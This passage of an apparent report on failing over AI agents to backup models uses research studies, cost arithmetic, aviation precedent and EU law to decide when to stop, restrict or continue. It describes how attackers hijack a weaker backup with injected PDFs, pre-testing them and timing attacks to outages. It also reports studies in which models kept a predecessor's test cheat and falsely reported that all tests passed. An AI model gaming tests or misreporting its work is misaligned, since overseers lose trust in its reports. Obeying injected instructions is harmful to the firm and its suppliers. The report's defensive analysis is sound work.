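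### How much history to hand over

Leaving out the history protects the backup from old injections, but it also makes the backup worse at the task. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured this in 58,000 runs on 500 coding tasks, most of them with a change of model partway through. The new model always received the edited files. In addition, it got the full conversation, a summary or nothing. These are the shares of tasks solved:

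| Handover | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full conversation | Summary by the outgoing model | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |

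(The results for single models differ between rows because each comparison covers only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.)

The top two rows resemble a failover to a weaker backup. The weaker model did much better than it would have alone, because it could build on the stronger model's work and see how that work had gone. The bottom two rows resemble a return to the primary, and in those cases the earlier conversation hindered the model that took over.

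Once the primary is down, it can't write a summary. The software would have to keep one up to date throughout the task, or the backup would have to write its own, which means reading the old emails and PDFs anyway. For the invoice agent, the software's checkpoint avoids both problems, because it contains nearly everything the backup needs and no text from strangers. A coding task is harder to reduce to such a record.

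The timing of the switch also matters. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model take over from GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of command-line tasks. When given the full conversation, Qwen solved 64.0% of the tasks if it took over 30% of the way through Sol's run, and 83.2% if it took over at 75%. Handovers tended to succeed once the stronger model had built something that ran, received test results and left only local repairs. An outage can happen before that point, so an agent that loses its primary model early in a difficult task has more reason to stop than one that is nearly finished.

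Switching models for only the last reply can change the result. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models on conversations that added new instructions at each turn. A model that wrote only the last reply scored between 8 percentage points lower and 13 higher than a model that had written the whole conversation. A quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect. They suggest replaying old conversations through a possible backup before relying on it. For example, a firm could cut off stored payment runs at random steps and have the backup finish them with a simulated bank.

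These experiments measured how well the new model did the work. None included a planted instruction in the work it took over, so no one has yet measured how often a backup model obeys an instruction that the previous model ignored.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Several other experiments from 2026 broke an agent's tools but kept the same model throughout. They show how agents cope when something changes in the middle of a task, though they don't measure failover between models.

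*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks over 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool was no longer available or a parameter had been renamed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Kraishan recorded separately whether the agent treated the result as a problem, whether it changed its next action, and whether it recovered, meaning it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

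Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that produced an error message but only 58.8% of the wrong values. When a tool disappeared, they noticed in 91.2% of trials but recovered in only 39.9%. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that figure, rather than 100%, is the natural baseline for recovery. Compared with it, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery.

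Reasoning models changed course 10.4 points more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but noticed problems 9.3 points less often and recovered about equally often. Telling two of the models to check every result did not measurably change how often they noticed a fault.

*OccuBench* (2026) also found that silent faults were harder for models to handle than explicit errors. Nine models completed 67.5% of simulated professional tasks when there were no faults, 62.6% when there were explicit errors, and 53.4% when data was missing or cut short without an error.

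A backup model usually is not told that it has taken over from another model. In the full-conversation handovers that Ganz and colleagues tested, the backup received no message that another model had done the earlier work. The obvious remedy is to add a notice. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested notices about faulty tools. Its software compared each tool result with rules learned from normal runs, such as that a price must be positive. If a result broke a rule, the software attached a note that described the problem and listed other tools the agent could try.

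The notes raised the completion rate for all four models in the main test, from 10.9% to 28.1% overall, and a fifth model went from completing 5 of 80 tasks to 20. The list of tools accounted for the improvement. In a separate test, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. The notes made no difference on another benchmark, where most tasks succeeded despite the fault and the agent completed 25 of 32 with or without them.

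If the same holds for a change of model, telling the backup only that it has taken over from another model will achieve little. It also needs instructions on what it may do now, for example that it can draft payments but not release them, and that it should send anything urgent to a named person.

### Air France 447

Pilots have received warnings of this kind too. An Airbus A330 normally flies under what Airbus calls normal law, in which computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and keep the plane within safe limits, so that even pulling the stick all the way back can't stall it. If the computers lose information they need, they switch to alternate law, which removes some of these protections. Below that is direct law, which moves the control surfaces in proportion to the stick and has none of these protections.

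On June 1, 2009, Air France 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, met ice crystals over the Atlantic. They blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the autopilot and automatic thrust then disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode in which the plane had no protection against stalling and responded more sharply when the pilot rolled it.

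The crew heard the autopilot disconnect and saw a message that the plane was in alternate law with protections lost. In the first minute, no message identified the disagreeing speeds as the cause. The two copilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, and one read out the words about alternate law and protections. But neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and they didn't discuss how they should fly without the protections.

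The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped because the system treats its readings as invalid when the measured speed is very low. Lowering the nose, the right response, could therefore bring the warning back. The BEA concluded that the crew never identified the stall. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

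The message about alternate law was accurate, and a pilot had read it aloud. It included the name of the new mode but not what the pilots now had to do themselves.

### Telling people about the switch

A clerk who sees "running on backup model" is in a similar position. A more useful notice would read, "The agent has been on a backup model since 5:42 p.m. It can't release payments. Compare every account number with our records before you approve a draft." The notice should stay on the payment approval screen until the primary model returns, so that a clerk who starts work at six also sees it.

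The software should write this notice, since models don't reliably report their own limits. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) subjected simulated healthcare agents to worsening disruptions. At the worst stage, the agents stated a limit on what they could do in 62 of 120 internal assessments, but in only 34 of 120 action plans, where they set out what they would communicate.

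Suppliers need to know if a payment will be late, but not which model the firm uses. The firm's accountants need a lasting record of which model handled each invoice, so that they can find the backup's work if it later turns out to have made a systematic error.

### Returning to the primary

When the primary is available again, the agent can return to it at once, at the next turn or at a checkpoint:

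| Return | Time on the backup | What the primary inherits |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Shortest | Work in any state, perhaps half an invoice |
| At the next turn | Until the agent finishes the current instruction | Usually a finished piece of work |
| At a checkpoint | Until the current invoice is settled | A state the software has recorded |

The solar telescope's agent returns to its primary model after one successful call, and Claude Code returns at the next turn after an outage. Waiting for the next turn suits a chat, where turns are short, but an invoice run may be a single turn, so the backup would finish the whole run before the primary returned. A checkpoint after each invoice limits the wait to a few minutes. But if the backup shows signs of a hijack, the software should stop it immediately.

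The primary also inherits whatever the backup did wrong. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, written a false record or gone along with misconduct. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. In one of them, Opus 5.5 called a faulty test a typo, kept the line the earlier model had added to get past it, and reported that all tests passed.

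Showing the new model exactly what the previous model had changed helped with one kind of cheating. An edited test file survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. But code written specially to pass a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 before.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simulated stock trading. When working alone, most of the models tested kept to their goal of maximizing profit despite pressure to cut emissions instead. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had given in to that pressure, several continued its policy. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results of Wu and colleagues are a better guide to current ones.

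The safest way to return to the primary model is therefore to start a new conversation from the software's own records and a list of everything the backup changed. The primary should check the backup's drafts against the original invoices and orders, and the software should compare any changed supplier details with a copy saved before the switch. For coding, it can even be better to discard the backup's work. When Ganz and colleagues moved tasks from Haiku to Opus with the full conversation, each task cost $1.61 on average and 69.2% succeeded. Starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's discarded work, and 79.2% would have succeeded. A firm can't discard payments that have already gone out, so the invoice agent has to reconcile them.

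Frequent switching makes these problems worse. Each switch to the backup and back adds two handovers, mixes the two models' work and exposes the backup again to any planted instructions. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that alternated between a weaker and a stronger model over a series of linked shopping or travel tasks. Models picked up habits from the history they inherited, such as how often they checked their work. In all 16 comparisons, the agent did better when the software summarized the weaker model's part before each return to the stronger one than when it passed on everything. These switches happened between tasks, where the state is tidier than in the middle of one. Li and colleagues suspect that frequent switching within a task would let errors build up, but they tested only single handovers.

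An overloaded provider can cause an agent to switch back and forth between models. If the primary model answers half of all requests at random, an agent that returns to it after one successful test call will soon have to switch again. Five test calls in a row would succeed only about 3% of the time, so the software can require several successful calls, spread over a few minutes, before the agent returns at the next checkpoint. It can also limit the number of switches, so that after a second failover within an hour the agent stays on the backup until a person intervenes.

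The A330's computers apply a stricter version of this rule. If the speed readings have disagreed too much for too long, the controls stay in alternate law for the rest of the flight. On Air France 447, the protections stayed off even though valid speeds came back after about a minute. Staying in the weaker mode avoids another change at a bad moment but leaves people without the protections for longer. If an invoice agent's backup can only draft payments, staying on the backup takes little more than some of the clerk's time. If the backup can release payments by itself, the firm shouldn't leave it running until someone happens to check.

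## Calculating whether to stop, restrict or continue

How long a firm can reasonably leave a backup running, and with which permissions, depends partly on what each hour costs. The firm can estimate the expected cost of stopping, restricting or continuing, meaning the average cost if the same situation came up many times. The arithmetic is easy, and although most of the inputs are guesses, the calculation shows which of them affect the decision.

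### The three costs

If the agent continues on the backup with all its permissions, the expected cost per hour is

continue = *a* × *p* × *H* + *E*

Here *a* is the number of attacks per hour, *p* is the attack success rate, *H* is the harm from each successful attack, and *E* is the hourly harm from the backup's ordinary errors.

If the agent stops, the cost per hour is

stop = *S* + *K*/*T*

*S* is the value of the service lost each hour. *K* is the one-off cost of the interruption, such as the staff time spent on invoice 35. Dividing *K* by *T*, the length of the outage in hours, converts it to an hourly cost.

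If the agent continues with fewer permissions, the cost per hour is

restrict = *a* × *p* × *h* + *e* + *F*

where *h* is the harm a hijacked backup can still do, *e* is the cost of the errors that still get through, and *F* is the value of the functions the firm has removed.

### The invoice agent's numbers

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Claude Opus 5 and its backup is GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic measured how often a single attempt at Gray Swan's attacks succeeded, and found rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other inputs are invented. The agent faces 0.1 attacks an hour. Each successful attack costs $50,000, far more than the agent's limit for a single payment, because a hijacked backup can change a supplier's account number and divert many payments. Stopping the agent costs $100 an hour. For now, the calculation leaves out ordinary errors and one-off costs.

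On the primary model, attacks cost 0.1 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $10 an hour. On the backup model, they cost 0.1 × 0.031 × $50,000 = $155 an hour. If the firm stops the backup from making payments, the harm per successful attack falls to $2,000, but losing that function costs $40 an hour.

| Option during the outage | Attack losses per hour | Lost service per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with all permissions | $155 | $0 | $155 |
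| Stop | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Restrict | $6 | $40 | $46 |

Restricting the backup is clearly cheapest. The same restriction on the primary would cost about $40 an hour to save less than $10, so on these numbers the firm is right to let the primary, but not the backup, pay invoices.

If restricting weren't possible, continuing would be cheaper than stopping for any harm below about $32,000. The two options cost the same at that threshold, where 0.1 × 0.031 × *H* = $100.

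The restricted backup can't send money, but it can draft a fraudulent payment that a clerk might release. The $2,000 is a 4% chance of that happening multiplied by $50,000. If the clerk misses one fraudulent draft in five, the harm rises to $10,000 and restricting costs $71 an hour. If the clerk misses half of them, restricting costs about $118 an hour, and stopping is cheaper. The case for restricting therefore depends heavily on someone reading the drafts.

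### Which inputs change the answer

The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Continue is cheapest | Restrict is cheapest | Stop is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per hour | 0.1 | Below 0.027 | 0.027 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |
| Attack success rate | 3.1% | Below 0.83% | 0.83% to 30% | Above 30% |
| Harm with all permissions | $50,000 | Below $14,900 | Above $14,900 | Never |
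| Harm when restricted | $2,000 | Never | Below $19,400 | Above $19,400 |
| Hourly cost of stopping | $100 | Never | Above $46 | Below $46 |
| Hourly cost of lost functions | $40 | Never | Below $94 | Above $94 |

Restricting costs the least across wide ranges of inputs, but a different backup can change the result. Claude Opus 4.8 has a single-attempt rate of 0.5%, so continuing on it with all permissions would cost $25 an hour, while restricting it would cost $41.

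Ordinary errors add to the cost of continuing. If the backup handles 20 invoices an hour, gets one in 200 wrong, and each mistake costs $200 to fix, errors add $20 an hour. A restricted backup makes the same mistakes, but a clerk has a chance to catch them before the payments go out.

One-off costs make stopping less attractive, especially in short outages. If an interruption costs $300 in staff time, stopping is cheaper than continuing only when the outage lasts more than about five and a half hours. The $100 an hour for stopping is an average, because the cost rises as due dates approach.

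A firm doesn't need to know every input precisely. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that information has no value if it can't change the decision. The firm gains nothing by working out whether a successful fraud costs $40,000 or $80,000, since restricting is cheapest either way.

Suppose again that Sol, the backup, falls for one attempt in seven in 22% of settings and for none in the rest. Restricting it in every setting costs about $46 an hour. If the firm could perfectly test Sol in the agent's own setting, it would restrict Sol only if that setting were among the 22%, and the expected cost would fall to about $15 an hour. Over 44 hours of outages a year, the test would save about $1,400. Real tests are less reliable, so they are worth less.

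The firm also has to count attacks in the same unit as the success rate. The figures above treat each attack as a single attempt. If each attacker tries 15 times, the success rates are 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. With one such attacker every ten hours, and counting the harm once per attacker, continuing costs $100 an hour on the primary and $1,000 on the backup. Restricting costs less on both, at $44 and $80 an hour, so on these numbers the primary shouldn't pay invoices unsupervised either.

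### Losses a firm can't recover from

At $155 an hour, 44 hours on the unrestricted backup cost an average of $6,820 a year, but the firm never loses that amount in an actual year. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 13%, so the firm loses nothing in roughly seven years out of eight and $50,000 or more in the other. A large company can treat these losses as a running cost. A small one with $50,000 in the bank might be unable to pay its staff after an attack and go out of business.

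The formula gives the same $155 for attacks that are 100 times rarer and 100 times more harmful. A firm with $1 million could absorb a $50,000 loss but not a $5 million one. The firm should therefore cap its total possible loss, whatever the expected cost, and have the bank or the payment software enforce the cap.

Stopping also leaves the firm more choices than continuing, because a late payment is easier to correct than a stolen one. When the inputs are very uncertain, this is a reason to prefer stopping, even if it costs somewhat more on average.

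### Attack rates nobody knows

The firm probably knows the success rate better than it knows how often criminals will write to it, which no benchmark can measure. If it used OpenAI's figure for Sol, 3.77%, continuing would cost $189 an hour instead of $155, and the ranking wouldn't change. But TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

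The firm can count the injections its filter catches. If the filter has caught none in 112 hours, the rate of attacks it can detect is below 0.027 an hour at 95% confidence, and a rate that low would favor continuing, according to the table. But this count excludes the attacks that the filter misses, which are the ones that reach the backup.

When a defender can only give a range for the attack probabilities, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the invoice agent meets between 0.01 and 0.5 attacks an hour. At the top of that range, continuing costs $775 an hour, stopping $100 and restricting $71, so the firm should restrict. If the rate could be as high as two an hour, continuing would cost $3,100, stopping $100 and restricting $164, so the firm should stop. The firm still has to estimate the highest plausible rate, which is difficult, though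 easier than settling on a single rate.

### Attackers who respond to the policy

Brown and Cox's main objection is that multiplying the probability of attack, the probability of success and the consequences works for earthquakes and equipment failures but can mislead when an intelligent opponent is involved, because the opponent can do research before choosing what to do.

The paper's example has two possible attacks on, say, two port cities. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both cities partly, which cuts the deaths in either to 200,000. By the ordinary calculation, the attacker will choose B, so the defender heavily protects B's target. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches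 to A if it wouldn't, protecting only against B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Protecting both cities saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

A fraudster can do this kind of research cheaply, because anyone can rent GPT-5.6 Sol, try many versions of a PDF on it, and send the firm only one that worked. Suppose such a PDF works half the time. Continuing then costs $2,500 an hour, restricting $140 and stopping $100, so a restriction that looked more than strict enough against average attacks now costs more than stopping.

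Attackers can also time their attacks, and Brown and Cox describe a patient one who waits until the chance of success is high enough. At 0.1 attacks an hour, the invoice agent faces 876 a year. If their timing were random, only four or five would fall within the 44 hours it runs on the backup. If one attacker in ten waits for an outage or causes one, the agent faces about two attacks an hour during that time. Continuing then costs over $3,200 an hour and restricting about $170, so stopping is again cheapest.

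Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, adds that the product formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its terms. Suppose 90% of attacks on the backup are clumsy, with a 1% success rate and $40,000 of harm, and 10% are skilled, with a 22% success rate and $140,000 of harm. The averages are still 3.1% and $50,000. But the skilled attacks succeed more often and do more damage, so the true expected loss is $344 an hour, more than twice the $155 calculated from the averages.

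Cox instead proposes predicting the attacker's best response to each defense and choosing the defense accordingly. If the firm lets the backup pay, a well-informed fraudster tests the PDF beforehand and waits for an outage. If the backup can only draft payments, the fraudster also has to fool a clerk, and may prefer another target. The attack rate during outages could then fall towards its normal level, a benefit of restricting the backup that a fixed value of *a* leaves out. If the firm stops completely, an outage helps only someone who wants to disrupt its payments.

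These papers are about terrorism, where attacks are rare and attackers may study one target for months. The simple formula is a fair approximation for mass fraud, which doesn't depend on any one firm's outages. It is least reliable when an attacker has chosen a specific firm.

### Harm to other people

The calculation so far covers only the firm's own losses, and leaving out other people's losses can bias the result in either direction. Suppose late payments cost the firm's suppliers another $80 an hour. Stopping then costs $180 in total, which is more than continuing. But if each successful attack also exposes the suppliers' bank details and costs them $50,000, continuing costs $310, so stopping is cheaper.

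Adding the suppliers' losses to the total corrects the bias but doesn't settle whether the firm may impose those losses. The suppliers never agreed to carry the risk of a weaker model to save the firm some overtime. The problem is more serious at the clinic, because saving on staff costs doesn't compensate a patient whose message about chest pain nobody reads. The clinic should first rule out any option that could cause such harm too often, then compare costs only among the rest.

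### How aviation limits severe failures

Aircraft certification works in roughly this order. In AC 25.1309, its guidance on aircraft systems, the FAA classifies each failure by its worst effects and allows worse failures to happen less often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
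| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The cost of delays or cancellations doesn't appear in this scale, so a manufacturer can't trade a more frequent catastrophe for better punctuality.

The last figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore wanted catastrophic system failures of all kinds combined to happen less than once in ten million flight hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

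The FAA has kept these values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe, but it doesn't treat them as accident targets or as sufficient by themselves. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't make it acceptable. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. For the invoice agent, this would mean that hijacking one model must never be enough to empty the firm's account. A daily limit at the bank, which the model can't change, would meet this requirement even if every probability in the calculation were wrong.

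With 0.1 attacks an hour and a 3.1% success rate, attackers hijack the backup about three times per 1,000 hours, which is more often than the FAA's guideline allows even for minor failures. They hijack the primary about twice per 10,000 hours, which the guideline allows only if the effects are minor. A firm would choose its own limits, since losing money isn't like losing an aircraft. But it could follow the same order, first deciding how often each kind of harm may happen and then removing permissions until the backup stays within those limits.

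The FAA's definition of external events covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, so its method gives no probability of an attack. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, manufacturers have to verify that a warning appears, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The FAA won't rely on estimates of human error like the 4% chance that a clerk releases a fraudulent draft, which is another reason to test clerks with fake drafts.

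### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act addresses both backups and stopping, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first may well be.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may do this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Article 14*, on the same site, requires that the people overseeing a system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

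Neither article determines whether a system should stop or continue when its primary model is unavailable. Article 15 allows both a backup and a fail-safe plan but requires neither. Article 14 gives people the power to stop the system but doesn't require it to stop by itself. Its wording does rule out a system that can only be stopped by cutting it off mid-task and leaving things in a dangerous state.

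A weak backup could still cause compliance problems under other parts of Article 15. High-risk systems must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must also declare their accuracy, and figures measured on the primary model may be wrong for the backup. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's behavior. A backup could help a system survive faults but make it less able to resist attacks, and the article doesn't rank the two duties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

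These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 15, but some systems that meet the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

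A system already on the market before those dates generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether adding a weaker backup counts as a significant change presumably depends on what the backup is allowed to do. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Technical standards might eventually give firms more detail. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, lists their delay as one reason for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are published, firms have to justify their own decisions about whether to switch to a backup or stop.

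## How to order a chain of backup models

A firm that lets its agent switch models also has to decide the order in which to try its backups. Existing software can automatically choose between companies that host the same model, but developers have to set the order of different models themselves.

### How developers order chains now

OpenRouter gives applications access to models from many providers. If several companies host the same model, OpenRouter prefers those without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It divides requests among these hosts in proportion to the inverse square of their price, so a host that charges $2 gets a quarter as many requests as one that charges $1.

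OpenRouter switches to a different model only if the developer has asked for it, because that is "a decision only you can make". The developer lists models in order of priority. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* explains that the service tries the next one if the first is down, over its rate limit or refuses on moderation grounds. LiteLLM also works through a fixed list, but it lets a team set default backups for any model without its own list, so an agent can end up with a backup that nobody chose for it.

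Developers can adjust these choices for speed, price or compliance. One OpenRouter setting blocks any switch to another host, which the guide describes as "Hard stop, no silent fallback". None of these options depends on how easily an attacker can hijack a model or on what the agent may do.

Ordering by general ability ignores the same things. For a browser agent without filters, it would put Opus 4.8 ahead of Sonnet 5, even though Opus 4.8 is far easier to hijack there.

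NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when autonomous agents use the wrong model tier?* (2026) recommends failing closed for sensitive actions instead of silently downgrading. Failing closed is sensible for payments, but it doesn't help a hospital whose patients need an answer.

### A procedure that starts from harm

The procedure below is a proposal. It combines the evidence on robustness, permissions, stopping and handovers, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

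```
BUILD THE CHAIN (in advance, for one task)
for each candidate backup:
    for each permission set, widest first:
        harm = worst credible harm with these permissions
        if the backup meets the robustness floor for that harm
           and is capable enough for the work:
            add the backup, permission set and time limit to the chain
            go to the next candidate
sort the chain by robustness band, then by capability
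end the chain with the task's defined stop

SWITCH (when the primary cannot or may not answer)
bring the task to a checkpoint
if the cause is a safety block:
    skip backups that the provider does not permit for it
for each remaining entry, in order:
    if the backup answers, its time limit has not run out
       and the protections around it pass their tests:
        apply the permission set, then record and announce the switch
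        run until the primary returns, the backup fails
            or the time limit runs out
        if the primary has returned: hand back at a checkpoint and finish
carry out the defined stop, then record and announce it
```

The worst credible harm is the worst outcome that could realistically follow if an attacker hijacked the backup or the backup made a serious mistake. It depends on the backup's permissions, so a backup that isn't robust enough to pay invoices may still be robust enough to draft payments.

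The robustness floor is the least robustness the firm will accept, which it can express as a maximum attack success rate. As in aircraft certification, worse harms get stricter limits. These limits are examples:

| Worst credible harm | Example | Highest attack success rate within 15 attempts | Width of a robustness band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Work that someone has to redo | 50% | One band for all backups |
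| Moderate | A fraudulent draft that a clerk will probably catch | 25% | 5 percentage points |
| Serious | Money or data that the firm can't get back | 3% | 1 percentage point |
| Severe | Injury or death | No backup model may act alone | None |

The bands keep small differences in test scores from determining the order. Two backups in the same band count as equally robust, so the more capable one goes first. If the worst harm is minor, every backup that meets the floor is in one band, and capability alone determines the order.

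Each backup's time limit runs from the start of the outage, not from when that backup takes over. Otherwise, a chain of three backups with three-day limits could keep a temporary arrangement going for nine days.

### Three tasks, three chains

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Opus 5 and the firm uses Gray Swan's results until it has its own. Opus 5, at 2.0%, meets the 3% limit for paying without supervision. Opus 4.8 (5.5%), Sonnet 5 (5.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) exceed that limit but meet the 25% limit for drafting, so they join the chain with the restrictions in the sample permission list. GPT-5.6 Luna, at 43.9%, exceeds both limits. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are in the same band, so Opus 4.8 goes first because it is more capable.

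Under the cost formula, Opus 4.8 could have kept making payments, because only 0.5% of single attacks against it succeed. The floor is stricter because it is based on an attacker who tries 15 times.

The coding agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol in an isolated environment, where it works on a copy of the code with no internet access or passwords. A person reviews its changes before they go into the product. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the firm throws the copy away. The worst harm is therefore minor, and both Terra (30.4%) and Luna meet the 50% limit with the agent's usual permissions. Terra goes first because it is more capable.

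This classification depends on how carefully people review the agent's code. A hijacked agent could write code with a hidden vulnerability, and isolation no longer contains the harm once someone adds that code to the product. The software should label everything a backup model wrote. If reviewers only skim those changes, the firm should treat the harm as serious.

The hospital's agent answers patients' routine questions and moves urgent messages to the front of the nurses' queue. Bad medical advice could kill someone, so no backup may answer patients. As in the clinic example, a backup may only move messages up the queue, alongside a fixed program that doesn't depend on the backup.

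Without even a weak backup, the hospital would have to read messages in order of arrival, and one about chest pain may wait for hours. Suppose one backup, hosted by a second provider, overlooks 3% of urgent messages, and another, on the hospital's own computers, overlooks 6%. An overlooked message stays in the queue, so either backup is much better than no sorting. The hospital should therefore exclude a backup only if urgent messages would wait longer with it than without it.

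A hijacked backup could still delay urgent messages by moving unimportant ones ahead of them. If the software limits it to 20 moves an hour and a nurse reads 30 messages an hour, the attacker can waste up to two-thirds of that nurse's time. Nurses therefore need a button that restores the original order.

| | Invoice agent | Coding agent | Hospital message agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First backup | Opus 4.8, drafts only | Terra, usual permissions | Second provider's model, sorting only |
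| Second backup | Sonnet 5, drafts only | Luna, usual permissions | Model on the hospital's computers, sorting only |
| Third backup | GPT-5.6 Sol, drafts only | None | None |
| Time limit | 3 days | Until the work is due | One shift, then a senior nurse decides |
| Defined stop | Payments locked, a named person alerted | Unfinished code saved | Nurses read every message, with extra staff |

A firm that runs the coding agent and the invoice agent through one gateway shouldn't give them the same default backups. Luna can do everything the coding agent normally does, but it shouldn't be in the invoice agent's chain.

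### The outages of September 3, 2026

The invoice agent's two most robust backups come from Anthropic, the company most likely to have trouble when the primary does. Sol, from OpenAI, is less likely to fail at the same time as the primary but is easier to hijack. How much Sol helps as a backup depends on how often the two companies have trouble at the same time.

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of September 3, 2026. Claude began returning errors at 9:23 a.m. Eastern time, Grok followed within minutes, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex failed at 10:43. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three companies' services to go down at once. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the status pages and found that the three incidents overlapped for 93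 minutes. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reported that OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes, so the worst of the overlap was probably shorter.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own figures for the past 90 days. ChatGPT was up 99.64% of the time and claude.ai 99.4%, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, both would be down for

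0.0036 × 0.006 × 90 days ≈ 3 minutes.

The overlap on September 3 alone was about 30 times that. But one event can't establish that the failures had a common cause, because even fully independent failures would produce a 93-minute overlap about once every eight years.

A second provider would still have helped. If September 3 was the only overlap in those 90 days, ChatGPT was working for more than 11 of the 13 hours when claude.ai was down. (These figures are for the chat products, and the services that agents use may do better or worse.)

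The companies have not identified a common cause for the overlapping ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no cloud downtime that day, and that OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceX, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had earlier agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which is also in Memphis. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" and did not name an outside company. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible but unproven. Either way, two competitors can depend on the same building, so a firm that wants an independent backup should ask where each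 provider runs its models.

### When models from one provider fail together

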